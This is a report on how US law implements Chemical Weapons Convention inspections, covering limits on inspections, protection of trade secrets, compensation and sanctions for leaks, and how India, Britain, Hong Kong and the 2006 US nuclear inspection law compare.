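The figure comes from Part VIII of the treaty's Verification Annex, which limits yearly inspections at these two kinds of plant to three plus 5 percent of the sites a state has declared, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 declared sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and then stops rising.

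The Act's limit on visits to a single site is also the same as the treaty's. A judge may authorise a second routine inspection in a year but not a third, and the treaty allows two a year at each of these sites and at each Schedule 2 plant.

The two caps of 20 cover different inspections. The treaty's cap applies only to Schedule 3 plants and makers of unscheduled organic chemicals. The Act's cap applies to "routine inspections in the United States", defined as all inspections under Article VI except initial ones, so it also includes routine inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 plants. If inspectors had made 7 routine visits to Schedule 2 plants and 13 to plants in the treaty's two capped categories by November, the treaty would allow 7 more visits in those categories. Read literally, the Act would not let a judge authorise any of them, because the next would be the 21st routine inspection of the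 year.

Congress probably meant to repeat the treaty's limit, and a judge might read the Act that way. If the judge did not, the difference would matter only late in a year with many inspections, at a plant whose owner had refused consent.

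## How does US law protect trade secrets, and who pays if they leak?

American law limits what inspectors may see in a plant and what officials may do with the information. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the firm can claim compensation from the US government, a right the treaty does not provide. These rules add to the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which allows the organization to require only the minimum information it needs.

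### What a visitor could learn

A trade secret is information, such as a formula or a way of running a reactor, that gives a firm an advantage because its competitors do not have it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science and technology, studied the risk to such secrets in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993). It explained that the basic methods for making most bulk chemicals are public, so a company's advantage often comes from know-how that slightly improves cost, yield or purity. Firms often keep this know-how secret instead of patenting it because a patent publishes the method, some countries do not enforce patents, and a small improvement to a known process may not qualify for one.

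A trained visitor could pick up such know-how in several ways:

- container labels may show who supplies the raw materials and how pure they are;
- instrument panels may show the exact temperature and pressure of a process;
- residue from a valve may reveal other products made with the same equipment;
- piping diagrams, together with a look at the plant, may allow an engineer to work out flow rates;
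- plant records may contain customer lists and details of the process.

Before the treaty was signed, the US government held a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, to test whether an inspector could steal trade secrets. A Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant joined the team with orders to spy. From what he saw and read, he worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. But he had two and a half days to spy, with no inspection duties, and was watched less closely than the rest of the team.

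A spy would have to join the inspection team that visited the right plant and know what to look for. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a rival would usually find it easier to hire or bribe an employee. It cited a 1992 survey in which 8 of 11 chemical companies reported attempts to steal their business information. Current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the incidents. The sample is tiny, and companies that had suffered thefts were probably more likely to reply, but the survey supports the agency's view that inspections might add only marginally to the threat the industry already faced. The risk is greatest for a small firm that depends on a single process.

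### Before and during the visit

Several of the protections depend on the definition of confidential business information in section 103(g) of the 1998 Act, now in the U.S. Code. It covers trade secrets and "privileged and confidential" commercial or financial information that comes from an American firm, the US government or an inspection on US territory. The examples include any chemical structure, plant design or operating method, and any sale or shipment of a chemical. They also include figures that identify the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses or makes, which are much of what firms must declare. The definition therefore determines how others must treat the information once they have it, not whether the OPCW can receive it.

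Section 304(e)(2) limits what inspectors may examine. It excludes financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, as well as sales and marketing data other than shipment records. It also excludes records that a firm keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules.

All these exclusions apply "unless required by the Convention", so they don't cover data that the treaty entitles inspectors to see. At a private Schedule 1 laboratory, for example, inspectors must check that the quantities made fit the declared purpose. If that purpose is research, they may need to see some research data. Unlike the ban on sending samples abroad, the exclusions cannot put the United States in breach of the treaty. They mainly give a plant manager grounds to ask why inspectors need a particular file. A facility agreement can give stronger protection, because it must list the areas, equipment,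 computers and records that inspectors may not examine at that site.

The government can also reject individual inspectors in advance. When deciding whether to object, the President must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has been involved in terrorism, has committed what would be a felony in the United States, or would endanger the country's "national security or economic well-being". The last ground would cover a suspected industrial spy.

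Under section 303(b)(2), an FBI agent must accompany each inspection team. In 2000, Congress exempted inspections of plants that destroy old chemical weapons, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Act does not explain the agent's role, which was probably to guard against espionage. A 1999 law that reimbursed the FBI up to $2 million for this work over two years is headed "Protection of United States Companies".

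Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety rules, may not join the team. The ban keeps a treaty inspection from doubling as a search for unrelated offences. A company with no connection to chemical weapons might still have a leaking drum or a missing guard rail, and would hesitate to admit inspectors if regulators came with them. Before the Act imposed this ban, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told clients in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Potential Effects on U.S. Industry* (1997) to keep both agencies out and resist any attempt to widen the inspection.

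Some lawyers had wanted to go further and stop prosecutors from using evidence of unrelated offences found during an inspection. They argued this would encourage firms to cooperate and make warrantless inspections easier to defend in court. Opponents replied that it would let companies use the treaty to escape prosecution for breaking other laws. Congress kept the regulators away but did not ban the use of such evidence.

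The protection is therefore weaker than it looks. If a Commerce Department escort sees solvent leaking into a drain, the Act does not stop the escort from telling the EPA. Even if the information is confidential, section 404 requires the government to give it to other federal agencies for enforcing "any other law".

### After the visit

Once the government holds a firm's data, a competitor might try to get it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone, including foreigners, request federal records. That law already had an exemption for trade secrets, but Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned that agencies had discretion over whether to use it. Section 404, as Congress passed it in 1998, replaced that discretion with a ban on releasing confidential business information in response to such requests, subject to four main exceptions.

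| Who may receive the information | Condition |
|---|---|
| The OPCW and other member states | The disclosure follows the treaty, including its confidentiality rules |
| Committees of Congress | The chair or the senior minority member asks in writing |
| Other federal agencies, and parties to legal proceedings | Agencies need it to enforce a law, or it is relevant to the case |
| Anyone else, including the public | The government decides that disclosure is in the national interest |

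The national-interest exception is the broadest. Executive Order 13128, which President Clinton signed in June 1999, has the State Department decide on such disclosures in coordination with the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. The firm normally gets 30 days' notice and may object at a hearing. The State Department must tell the firm the outcome at least ten days before any disclosure.

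The order forbids disclosures that would harm national security or law enforcement, but it does not mention harm to the company. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A company that loses at the hearing would have to rely on the Act or the Constitution.

Officials who wilfully leak confidential business information, knowing that the disclosure is prohibited, face up to five years in prison, a fine and the forfeiture of property. Section 404(f) extends these rules to the OPCW's staff, but the treaty gives inspectors immunity from prosecution unless the Director-General waives it. Even then, the inspector would have to be in the custody of a government willing to prosecute. The Senate also requires the US to withhold half its contribution over an unresolved leak, which adds some pressure.

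### Why a trade secret counts as property

Imprisoning the person who leaked a trade secret would not compensate the company, but the Fifth Amendment entitles it to compensation if the government has taken its property for public use. It was not obvious that this rule covered trade secrets, because a secret is only information and its owner still has it after a leak.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) settled the point. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the EPA to register its pesticides. At the time, the law allowed the agency to publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation.

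The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's data were property to the extent that they were trade secrets under the law of Missouri, its home state. Like other property, a trade secret can be sold, held in trust or passed to a trustee in bankruptcy. Its value lies in the owner's ability to keep it from others, so disclosure destroys the property even if the information is still useful to the owner.

But the Court held that whether a disclosure was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972, the pesticide law contained no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it. From then until September 1978, the law explicitly protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets, and disclosing those data could be a taking. After that, Monsanto submitted data knowing that the law allowed some disclosure, so disclosure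 within those limits was not a taking.

The ban on disclosure in section 404 resembles the pesticide law's 1972 promise of confidentiality. It gives a firm good reason to expect secrecy, which strengthens the firm's claim if an official or inspector leaks its data. The exceptions weaken a firm's claim, because the firm has notice that the government may disclose information in the national interest. The government could argue that such a disclosure is not a taking, just as disclosure under the pesticide law after 1978 was not. The comparison is imperfect because the Court described Monsanto's submission as voluntary, in return for permission to sell pesticides, whereas the 1998 Act makes declarations compulsory.

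### The claim against the United States

*Ruckelshaus* concerned disclosure by a US agency. The Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1993 that it was harder to apply the law to a leak by an international inspector. The company could not sue the OPCW, which has immunity. An inspector might be unable to pay, and it would be hard to prove that a foreign competitor had received the secret. The US government could argue that it was not responsible for an inspector who had exceeded his authority. It could also rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent.

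Section 103 removes both of the government's defences by treating anything done under the treaty as a US action for a public purpose and by waiving the government's immunity. Firms may therefore sue the United States if OPCW staff take their property. Claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears cases about money owed by the government, although ordinary district courts can hear claims of up to $10,000.

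A company must notify the State Department at least a year before it sues. During that year the department must seek redress through diplomacy and any other remedies it considers appropriate. The wait does not count towards the deadline for bringing the case.

In court, the company must first make a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to succeed if nobody answers it. It must show that OPCW staff disclosed or took its information without authorization. The government must then disprove the claim. In deciding whether the company has done enough, the court considers:

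- how valuable and how significant the information is;
- whether others could already obtain it;
- how far it rests on patents, trade secrets or other protected property;
- whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

The last factor helps companies most. Often the first sign of a theft is a competitor selling a similar product more cheaply, and a company may never find out how the secret leaked. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that firms would never win if Congress demanded proof of an exact causal link, but that demanding too little would make the government the insurer of last resort for secrets lost in other ways. It suggested that a firm have to show that the treaty was more likely than not the cause, and perhaps that the firm had tried to protect the secret. Congress chose a rule more generous to firms. Critics feared that this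 rule would encourage unfounded claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003).

Section 103(b) also allows lawsuits in a district court for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence or the misuse of a trade secret. As written, the law does not require the year's notice for these lawsuits, but it also does not shift the burden of proof. A company with strong evidence might prefer this quicker route.

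### Recovering the money

Congress did not intend American taxpayers to bear the final cost. The Attorney General may sue a foreign state that directed its national to steal a secret and then refused to reimburse the United States. The company whose secret was stolen may also sue the foreign person or business that received it, and sanctions back up both kinds of lawsuit.

| Target | When sanctions apply | Minimum length | Main effects |
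|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW inspector or employee | A court holds the United States liable for what the person did | 10 years | Frozen assets; no loans from US banks; no controlled exports |
| Foreign person or company | It knowingly helped or induced such a person to disclose a secret | 10 years | The same |
| Foreign state | The President finds persuasive information that it knowingly did so | 5 years | No arms sales or most aid; no landing rights for state-owned airlines |

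The government may suspend the sanctions if the target repays it in full. The President may also waive sanctions against a state on national security grounds, but section 103 does not allow such waivers for individuals or companies. A separate rule bars OPCW staff from the United States if they wilfully disclosed a secret and the government was held liable for the loss. It also bars people who trade in stolen secrets, and the spouses and young children of anyone barred under the rule.

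### A claim from leak to payment

Suppose a small company in New Jersey uses a secret catalyst to make thiodiglycol, the ink solvent on Schedule 2, more cheaply. Inspectors visit in March 2027. In February 2028 a foreign competitor starts selling thiodiglycol made with the same catalyst. The company estimates that its secret was worth $15 million before the leak and is now worth $3 million.

| Date | What happens |
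|---|---|
| April 2028 | The company tells the State Department that it intends to sue |
| April 2028 to April 2029 | The department asks the OPCW to investigate and seeks payment from those responsible |
| April 2029 | With no settlement, the company sues in the Court of Federal Claims |
| 2030 | The court rules for the company, and the Treasury pays it $12 million |
| After the ruling | The government imposes sanctions on the inspector and the competitor, and lifts them if it gets its $12 million back |

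The company's evidence might include its own security records and the American escort's notes, which show that one inspector copied the label on a catalyst drum. A former employee of the competitor might testify that it bought the information. This evidence, along with the timing of the new product, would probably be enough for a prima facie case.

The government would then need to show that the competitor had found the catalyst by itself or obtained it from someone else. The best evidence would be the competitor's laboratory notebooks, but these are abroad, and the competitor has no reason to help. The government could therefore lose even if the inspector had done nothing wrong. The inspector, who is not a party to the case, would then face ten years of sanctions, partly because the government could not disprove the claim.

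The result might differ if the company's only evidence were the timing. If the court still ruled for it without deciding which team member was responsible, the Treasury would pay but the government would have no clear target for sanctions.

### Do the liability rules change behaviour?

The sanctions give inspectors some reason to be cautious about more than secrets. They apply to an inspector whenever a court holds the United States liable for a tort, which could include an accident. An inspector who broke an expensive instrument could face ten years of sanctions if nobody repaid the government. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that a firm violating the treaty might try to intimidate honest inspectors by falsely accusing them of spying, and the 1998 Act makes such an accusation more threatening.

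These sanctions probably have little effect on inspectors, because many have no American assets or bank loans to lose, and the sanctions apply only after a court has held the United States liable for what an inspector did. The rules may have more influence on the American officials who escort the inspectors. Since the US government pays for leaks, its escorts have a financial reason to keep inspectors away from anything they do not clearly need to see.

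The Act makes it less risky for firms to consent to inspections, because a company that lets inspectors in has the same right to compensation as one that insists on a warrant. This was probably not decisive in winning industry's support for the treaty, since the main trade associations had backed it before section 103 existed. They had also wanted a simple administrative process for settling claims, but Congress required firms to sue instead, and a claim for taken property starts with a year's wait. A large company can survive the delay, but a small one that depends on a single secret might go out of business first.

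It is unclear whether any firm has made a claim. Section 309 requires the President's annual report to Congress to identify anyone claiming to have lost trade secrets, explain what happened and describe the government's efforts to remedy the loss. The report must also cover possible industrial espionage and misconduct by inspectors. It has a classified version, so a claim could be recorded there without becoming public. A company could also settle or give up during the year of notice.

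The other evidence suggests that leaks have been rare, at least in the treaty's first decade. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2003 that no one had been prosecuted for unlawful disclosure, although a firm can lose a secret without anyone being prosecuted. In 2007, Tucker judged that the OPCW had avoided any significant breach.

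## Did other countries, and US nuclear law, adopt similar protections?

India adopted three American restrictions in its implementing law of 2000, which forbids sending samples abroad, lets the government refuse some inspections and allows it to exempt mixtures. But the law gives firms no right to turn inspectors away and no compensation if a secret leaks. Britain's law contains none of those three restrictions, and neither did the bill that Hong Kong's government proposed in 2001. The law most similar to the 1998 Act is another American one, which Congress passed in 2006 for nuclear inspections.

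### What India enacted

India matters to the treaty because of the size of its chemical industry. Patel (2015) reports in *The state practice of India and the development of international law* that the industry makes nearly 70,000 commercial products and accounts for an eighth of the country's industrial production. Several Indian companies make chemicals that can also be used to make weapons. One of them, United Phosphorus, makes phosphorus trichloride, the nerve agent precursor in the Louisiana example. In 1992 India suspended the company's export licence for shipping another precursor to Syria. India also had chemical weapons of its own. It denied this in a 1992 joint declaration with Pakistan, but declared them after the treaty came into force and announced in March 2009 that it had destroyed them all.

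In India, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* received the President's assent on 26 August 2000, less than two years after the American law. The government brought it into force on 1 July 2005, except for two sections on registering firms. International inspectors had already made 23 visits to Indian industrial sites by the end of 2004, according to *Verification*, from India's National Authority (NACWC).

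Three of the Act's clauses have American counterparts.

| Subject | India's Act of 2000 | The US Act of 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Section 19(7): no analysis in a laboratory outside India | Section 304(f)(1): no analysis in a laboratory outside the United States |
| Refusal | Section 4: the government may refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on security or economic grounds | Section 307: the President may refuse an inspection of any facility on security grounds |
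| Mixtures | Section 51: the government decides which concentrations are exempt | Section 402: exempt below 10 percent (Schedule 2) or 80 percent (Schedule 3) |

India's ban on exporting samples is practically the same as the US ban. Section 19 gives inspectors the right to take samples and analyse them on site, but bars sending any to "any laboratory situated outside the territory of India". The text, which India's National Authority (NACWC) publishes as *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, has no exception for a firm that would welcome a foreign analysis, and officials have no discretion to make one. India therefore runs the same risk of breaching the treaty as the United States.

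Section 51 is more flexible than its American counterpart because the Indian government can set or change a threshold by publishing a notice in the official gazette. It can therefore follow the OPCW's guidelines without going back to Parliament, but it could also set a threshold far above them, because the section names no maximum. The Indian exemption is also wider in one respect. The American one does not affect challenge inspections, whereas The Gazette of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) exempts mixtures from the treaty's provisions on "inspection" without distinguishing between kinds of inspection.

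### How far does India's power to refuse go?

Section 4 applies where the government considers an inspection to be "against the interest of national security or economic interests of India". Section 307 has no economic ground, and the treaty does not recognise one as a reason for refusing an inspection. The Indian Act does not define "economic interests", and almost any inspection has some economic cost, if only because managers have to stop their normal work. Section 4 also omits the American requirement that a refusal be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons.

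But section 4 covers far fewer places, because it mentions only a "Chemical Weapons Production Facility", a term the Act takes from the treaty. Broadly, this means buildings or equipment designed or used since 1946 to make chemical weapons or fill munitions with them, which excludes an ordinary pesticide plant. Section 19 also treats the two separately. One paragraph gives inspectors power over people who make or use scheduled chemicals, and another gives them power over places where a weapons production facility exists.

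Read literally, the power to refuse an inspection under section 4 is very awkward to use. Suppose another state accuses India of making a nerve agent at a pesticide plant in Gujarat and requests a challenge inspection. India insists that the plant makes only pesticides. If that is true, section 4 does not apply, and section 19(2) allows a challenge inspection of "any Facility or location". To refuse under section 4, the government would have to contradict its own claim by treating the plant as a weapons production facility.

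The government could argue that section 4 covers any inspection that is looking for such a facility. The economic ground gives this reading some support, because India has an obvious economic interest in shielding a commercial plant, but it is hard to see what economic interest it would have in shielding an old weapons plant. The drafters may have had commercial plants in mind and chosen the wrong term. On the narrow reading, section 4 now covers little, because India has destroyed its declared weapons facilities, some after using them for a time to destroy the weapons.

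Section 3 gives the treaty provisions printed in the Act's schedule "the force of law in India", regardless of any other law. The treaty requires India to accept challenge inspections and allows inspectors to send samples to designated laboratories, so the Act may contain both the obligation and the exception to it. Section 51 avoids this conflict because it applies notwithstanding anything else in the Act, but sections 4 and 19(7) have no such wording. An Indian court would probably still apply them, because judges usually prefer a specific rule to a general one and "any other law" seems to mean laws other than the Act itself. Still, a lawyer could argue that section 3 overrides them, an argument that is not available under the 1998 Act.

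The Act also provides for less drastic responses to an accusation. The National Authority's functions include negotiating managed access during a challenge inspection and countering "any frivolous or defamatory request" against India. Both are compatible with the treaty, which has procedures for each.

### What Indian firms did not get

An American plant owner may refuse inspectors entry, but an Indian owner who does so commits an offence. Section 21 of the Indian Act makes it a crime to refuse an inspector's request wilfully and "without reasonable excuse", or to delay or obstruct the team. Under section 45, obstruction or non-compliance is punishable by one year to life in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. The same range applies to making chemical weapons.

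In India, international inspectors do not need a warrant. Magistrates can issue warrants under section 22, but these are for arresting suspects and searching for evidence of offences. The Indian enforcement officers who escort inspectors may enter any building to carry out the National Authority's functions, which include managing inspections. The Authority can also order a company to close, or have its water and electricity cut off, so few firms would resist for long.

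The government does keep discretion over prosecutions, because no court may hear a case under the Act without approval from the central government or a body it names. If officials privately welcomed a firm's refusal, they could withhold that approval. The firm would then face little risk of punishment, even though it would still have no right to refuse.

The Act also protects trade secrets differently. Anyone who unlawfully discloses confidential information obtained by the National Authority or its officers faces between one year and life in prison, compared with a maximum of five years in the United States. But the Act creates no claim for compensation like the one in section 103 of the 1998 Act, and section 52 bars lawsuits against the government and its officials for anything done in good faith. If a small company lost its only valuable process through an honest mistake, it could receive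 no compensation, and nobody might be punished.

Patel calls it a "glaring" gap that India's Act does not address privacy, self-incrimination, due process or the admissibility of evidence. American lawyers spent years on privacy before Congress passed the US Act in 1998. India adopted the American measures that protect the state or leave a decision to it, but not those that protect a firm against its own government.

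### Did India copy the American text?

There is good circumstantial evidence that India copied these provisions from US law. Neither a national ban on exporting samples nor a general power to refuse inspections comes from the treaty, and both appeared in India's law 22 months after Congress enacted them. The two countries' sample clauses match almost word for word. Tucker reported in 2001 that India had taken steps to copy the American provisions, although he cited no document.

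Nothing in the parliamentary record confirms it. Lok Sabha's *Discussion on the Chemical Weapons Convention Bill, 2000* (2000) records the lower house's debate on 16 August, after the upper house had passed the bill. No speaker mentioned the 1998 Act as a model. The house adopted clause 4 without discussing it, and approved the clauses on samples and mixtures in blocks with dozens of others. Rupchand Pal remarked in passing that the government would not allow inspections that touched on national security.

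Members often mentioned the United States for other reasons. Mani Shankar Aiyar, of the opposition Congress party, said the government had deliberately held the bill back until the Americans ratified the treaty. India itself had ratified it earlier, in September 1996. Other members suspected that the government was rushing the bill to please Washington before the Prime Minister's visit. Suresh Prabhu, the minister in charge, denied this and pointed out that he had introduced the bill months earlier. G. M. Banatwalla cited the US Senate as a legislature that guarded its powers over treaties, and proposed that Parliament approve any future amendments before they became Indian law. The house voted his proposal down.

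Indian politicians were therefore following American practice closely, and the officials who drafted the bill could easily have read the 1998 Act. But the narrower list of places in section 4, the economic ground and the flexible threshold in section 51 are their own. They also seem to have drawn on British law, because the offence of refusing a request "without reasonable excuse" closely resembles one in Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Most likely, they adapted clauses from several countries' laws. India may also have wanted the restrictions for its own reasons and found them easier to adopt once the United States had done so.

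India's *Chemical Weapons Convention (Amendment) Act, 2012* left the provisions on samples, refusal and mixtures unchanged. It amended five sections, mainly to allow thresholds for registering firms, tighten the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the treaty, and widen the choice of enforcement officers. Parliament repealed the amending Act in 2015, but included a clause that preserved its effects.

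The Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers' *The Chemical Weapons Convention (Amendment) Bill, 2010* (2010) explains that India needed the officers because its National Authority was a small office in New Delhi, while the country had declared 582 plant sites in March 2010. In 2020 the Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) updated the Act's list of Schedule 1 chemicals after the OPCW's members had extended the treaty's list. India has also kept the restrictions.

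### Laws that took another course

Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the treaty came into force and two years before the American law. Under section 25, a minister authorises each inspection in a document that describes the area and names the inspectors. The authorisation gives the inspectors the rights of access that the treaty's Verification Annex provides. A police officer may help at the request of the British escort and may use reasonable force. The site's owner can ask to see a copy of the authorisation but cannot demand a warrant, and wilful obstruction is an offence.

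The British Act also stops owners from using lawsuits to delay an inspection, by barring any court challenge to the validity of an authorisation until the inspection is over. The owner of the Ohio warehouse could go to court while the treaty's five days ran out, but a British owner would have to let the inspectors in first and sue later. This helps enforce the treaty, since a late inspection may find nothing. It is harsh on an owner whose objection is sound, because the inspectors will already have seen the site by the time a court can rule.

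British law does not forbid sending samples abroad or expressly empower ministers to refuse an inspection. But under the Act a minister "may" issue an authorisation and does not have to, so a government could keep inspectors out by not signing one. It would then be in breach of the treaty with no statute to cite in its defence, whereas an American President could at least cite section 307 domestically.

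Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own legal system, proposed something similar. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Bill* (2001) let either the Commissioner of Customs and Excise or a magistrate authorise an international inspection. The government's summary of the bill lists offences connected with inspections and a ban on disclosing information about particular businesses, but no restriction on exporting samples and no power to refuse. Officials surveyed the chemical industry in 1998 and 2001 and reported that it raised no concerns. Very few local firms handled the relevant chemicals, and most of those only imported them, so Hong Kong is weak evidence of what a large industry would have asked for.

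The bill also documents borrowing. A drafters' note beside a clause on definitions identifies the section of Australia's 1994 Act that the clause resembles. India's Act has no such notes.

| Law | If a firm refuses entry | Samples sent abroad | Government's power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998 | Officials need a warrant | Banned | Any facility, on security grounds |
| India, 2000 | The firm commits an offence; inspectors need no warrant | Banned | Weapons production facilities, on security or economic grounds |
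| Britain, 1996 | A minister's authorisation is enough, and police may use force | No ban | No express power |
| Hong Kong, 2001 bill | A customs official or a magistrate can authorise the inspection | No ban listed | None listed |

These laws are too few to show what most of the treaty's 193 members do. But they show that a government can give inspectors the access the treaty requires without a criminal warrant, a ban on exporting samples or a power of refusal. Britain has a sizeable chemical industry and protects its secrets through the treaty's safeguards and a ban on disclosure. Britain has no written constitution that limits searches, though, so it is a better comparison for the American rules on samples and refusals than for those on warrants.

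The OPCW has done little to steer countries towards one approach. Its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) contains sample clauses, but they are explicitly illustrations rather than a model. The OPCW's *Legislation compendium* collects existing laws for governments to consult when drafting their own. This encourages drafters to learn from one another, which can spread restrictive clauses as easily as helpful ones.

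### What is known about Russia?

There is very little evidence that Russia adopted similar protections. The main evidence is part of one sentence by Tucker, which says that Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the American provisions. He did not name a law or a bill, or specify whether Russia wanted to keep samples at home, refuse inspections, exempt plants or do all three. "Initiated steps" could mean anything from a draft in a ministry to a bill before parliament. His remark about India was well founded, which is some reason to take the one about Russia seriously, but India had already passed its law when he wrote.

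Russia should not count as a second confirmed case of copying, because the evidence here is a prediction and a motive, not a law. Michael Krepon predicted that Russia would follow the American rule on samples. It had a motive to do so, since it had declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, and had many sensitive sites. It would also give up relatively little by following the rule, because it now has two designated laboratories of its own.

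### The American law on nuclear inspections

The closest imitation of the 1998 Act is another US law, the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which Congress passed in 2006. It governs certain visits by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It was the second half of a law whose first half opened the way to civil nuclear trade with India.

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each country signs separately. It requires countries to report more about their nuclear activities, including the manufacture of specialised equipment, and lets inspectors visit a wider range of places at short notice,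 which is called complementary access. The United States signed its version in 1998, and it came into force in January 2009.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so the country has made no promise to forgo nuclear weapons for inspectors to check. It accepted the protocol largely to encourage others to do the same, and to answer the complaint that inspections burdened only companies in countries without nuclear weapons. But inspections still affect private American firms, and Congress protected them with the methods it had already used for chemical plants.

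| Device | Chemical inspections (1998 Act) | Nuclear inspections (2006 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason" | The same words |
| Warrant | Administrative for routine inspections, criminal for challenge inspections | Administrative in every case |
| Records normally off limits | Financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data, among others | Almost the same list |
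| US officials kept away | Environmental and workplace safety regulators | The same, plus mine safety regulators |
| Samples | No analysis abroad | No environmental sampling unless the President makes certain findings |
| Public requests for information | Barred, with exceptions | Exempt from disclosure |
| Compensation for leaked secrets | A special claim against the United States | No special claim |

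The drafters almost certainly started from the earlier text, because whole passages recur, including the exclusion of records that firms keep to comply with environmental rules. The evidence that India borrowed is weaker, consisting of one close match and two looser ones.

The most important change concerns warrants. Suppose a company in Tennessee makes parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges and reports one workshop, but the IAEA suspects there is a second and asks to see it. If the owner refuses, the government can apply for an administrative warrant on either of two grounds. One is that the IAEA chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria, as in a routine chemical inspection. The other is that specific evidence gives probable cause to believe that the company's report is wrong or incomplete, and that the site contains evidence of this.

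The second ground fits the Tennessee case. It still requires real evidence, but it is easier to show that a report is incomplete than that someone violated a weapons ban, and a judge who receives a complete affidavit must issue the warrant promptly. Congress evidently thought in 2006 that an administrative warrant could satisfy the Constitution even when inspectors suspected a particular site. No court has ruled on this, but the 2006 Act weakens the argument that the Fourth Amendment forced Congress to require criminal warrants for challenge inspections in 1998.

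Unlike the chemical law, the nuclear law makes an exception for inspections at very short notice. When IAEA inspectors are already at a nuclear site, the protocol lets them ask to see another building there on two hours' notice or less. Officials may then let them in without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment permits.

The rules on samples also differ. IAEA inspectors often wipe surfaces with a cloth or collect soil and water, because tiny particles can reveal what a plant has handled. The 2006 Act restricts the collection of these samples but does not regulate where laboratories may analyse them. Before inspectors may collect any, the President must find, among other things, that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance.

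A nuclear sample from Tennessee seems unlikely to help inspectors detect a secret plant on another continent, unless they are testing a new technique. American cooperation could make it easier to ask other countries to accept sampling, but in section 254 Congress barred the President from counting the value of "setting a good example" or of building political support for sampling elsewhere. In 1998, critics of the chemical law had based their own argument on the influence of the American example.

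### An exclusion that the treaty grants

The two laws differ most in how the government may refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Under Article 1, the American protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to related places or information. The 2006 Act implements this exception by keeping such Defense and Energy Department sites off the US list of declared sites and closed to inspectors.

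The IAEA agreed to this exclusion when it signed the protocol, which gives the United States the right to turn inspectors away from a warhead factory. No other government can call such a refusal a breach. Section 307 of the chemical law has no such basis in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The exclusion is also harder for others to copy. It depends on the special position of a nuclear-weapon state, and the IAEA's standard protocol for countries without nuclear weapons does not include it. If Iran passed a law claiming the same right, the IAEA could reply that Iran had never negotiated such an exclusion. The chemical treaty, by contrast, places the same obligations on all its members, so the United States cannot cite a special status to explain why it may make an exception for itself but India may not.

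## Did these national laws weaken verification?

National laws could weaken verification by delaying inspections, by limiting what inspectors see, or by encouraging other governments to adopt similar restrictions. The United States delayed inspections of its chemical plants for three years, but mostly because it had no implementing law, not because of the protections Congress later wrote into one. There is little evidence that those protections have limited what inspectors see in American plants. There is more evidence that other countries imitated the United States, although some of what they copied was the behaviour of American officials rather than the 1998 Act.

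### Three years without an American declaration

A new member has 30 days to send the OPCW its initial declaration. The United States joined on 29 April 1997 and declared its chemical weapons stocks, former weapons factories and defence laboratories. It did not declare its industrial plants until early May 2000, and inspectors could not make routine visits to them before then.

Tucker attributes the delay to the difficulty of passing the implementing law and to a squabble over which agency would take the lead. The dates can be used to estimate roughly how much of the delay came from each.

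| Period | Length | What held up the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 to October 1998 | 18 months | Congress had not passed an implementing law |
| October 1998 to June 1999 | 8 months | Agencies disagreed about their roles until Clinton signed an executive order |
| June 1999 to May 2000 | 10 months | Officials issued the rules, and firms compiled their data |

The lack of a law therefore accounts for about half of the delay, and the dispute between agencies for a little under a quarter. Publishing the rules and collecting the data would have taken up some of the last ten months in any case. Smithson estimated in mid-1999 that these steps would take at least six months.

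The government needed a law because it could not otherwise compel firms to cooperate. The Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* cite the 1998 Act as the authority for requiring companies to submit declarations and admit inspectors. A law without any of the protections would also have given it this power. The protections don't seem to have delayed the bill either, since it failed twice over unrelated provisions. Republicans may have delayed it by using it to settle issues left over from ratification, but the accounts don't include an estimate of how long.

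While American plants were closed to inspectors, other countries' plants received more of the visits, with the largest share going to the European Union, according to Tucker. Smithson writes that France, Germany, Italy and China threatened in the OPCW's Executive Council to stop inspections on their territory until the United States declared its industry. In 1999 the European states refused further inspections. Iran, which was late with its own declaration, could point to the American example, and Washington could not credibly object.

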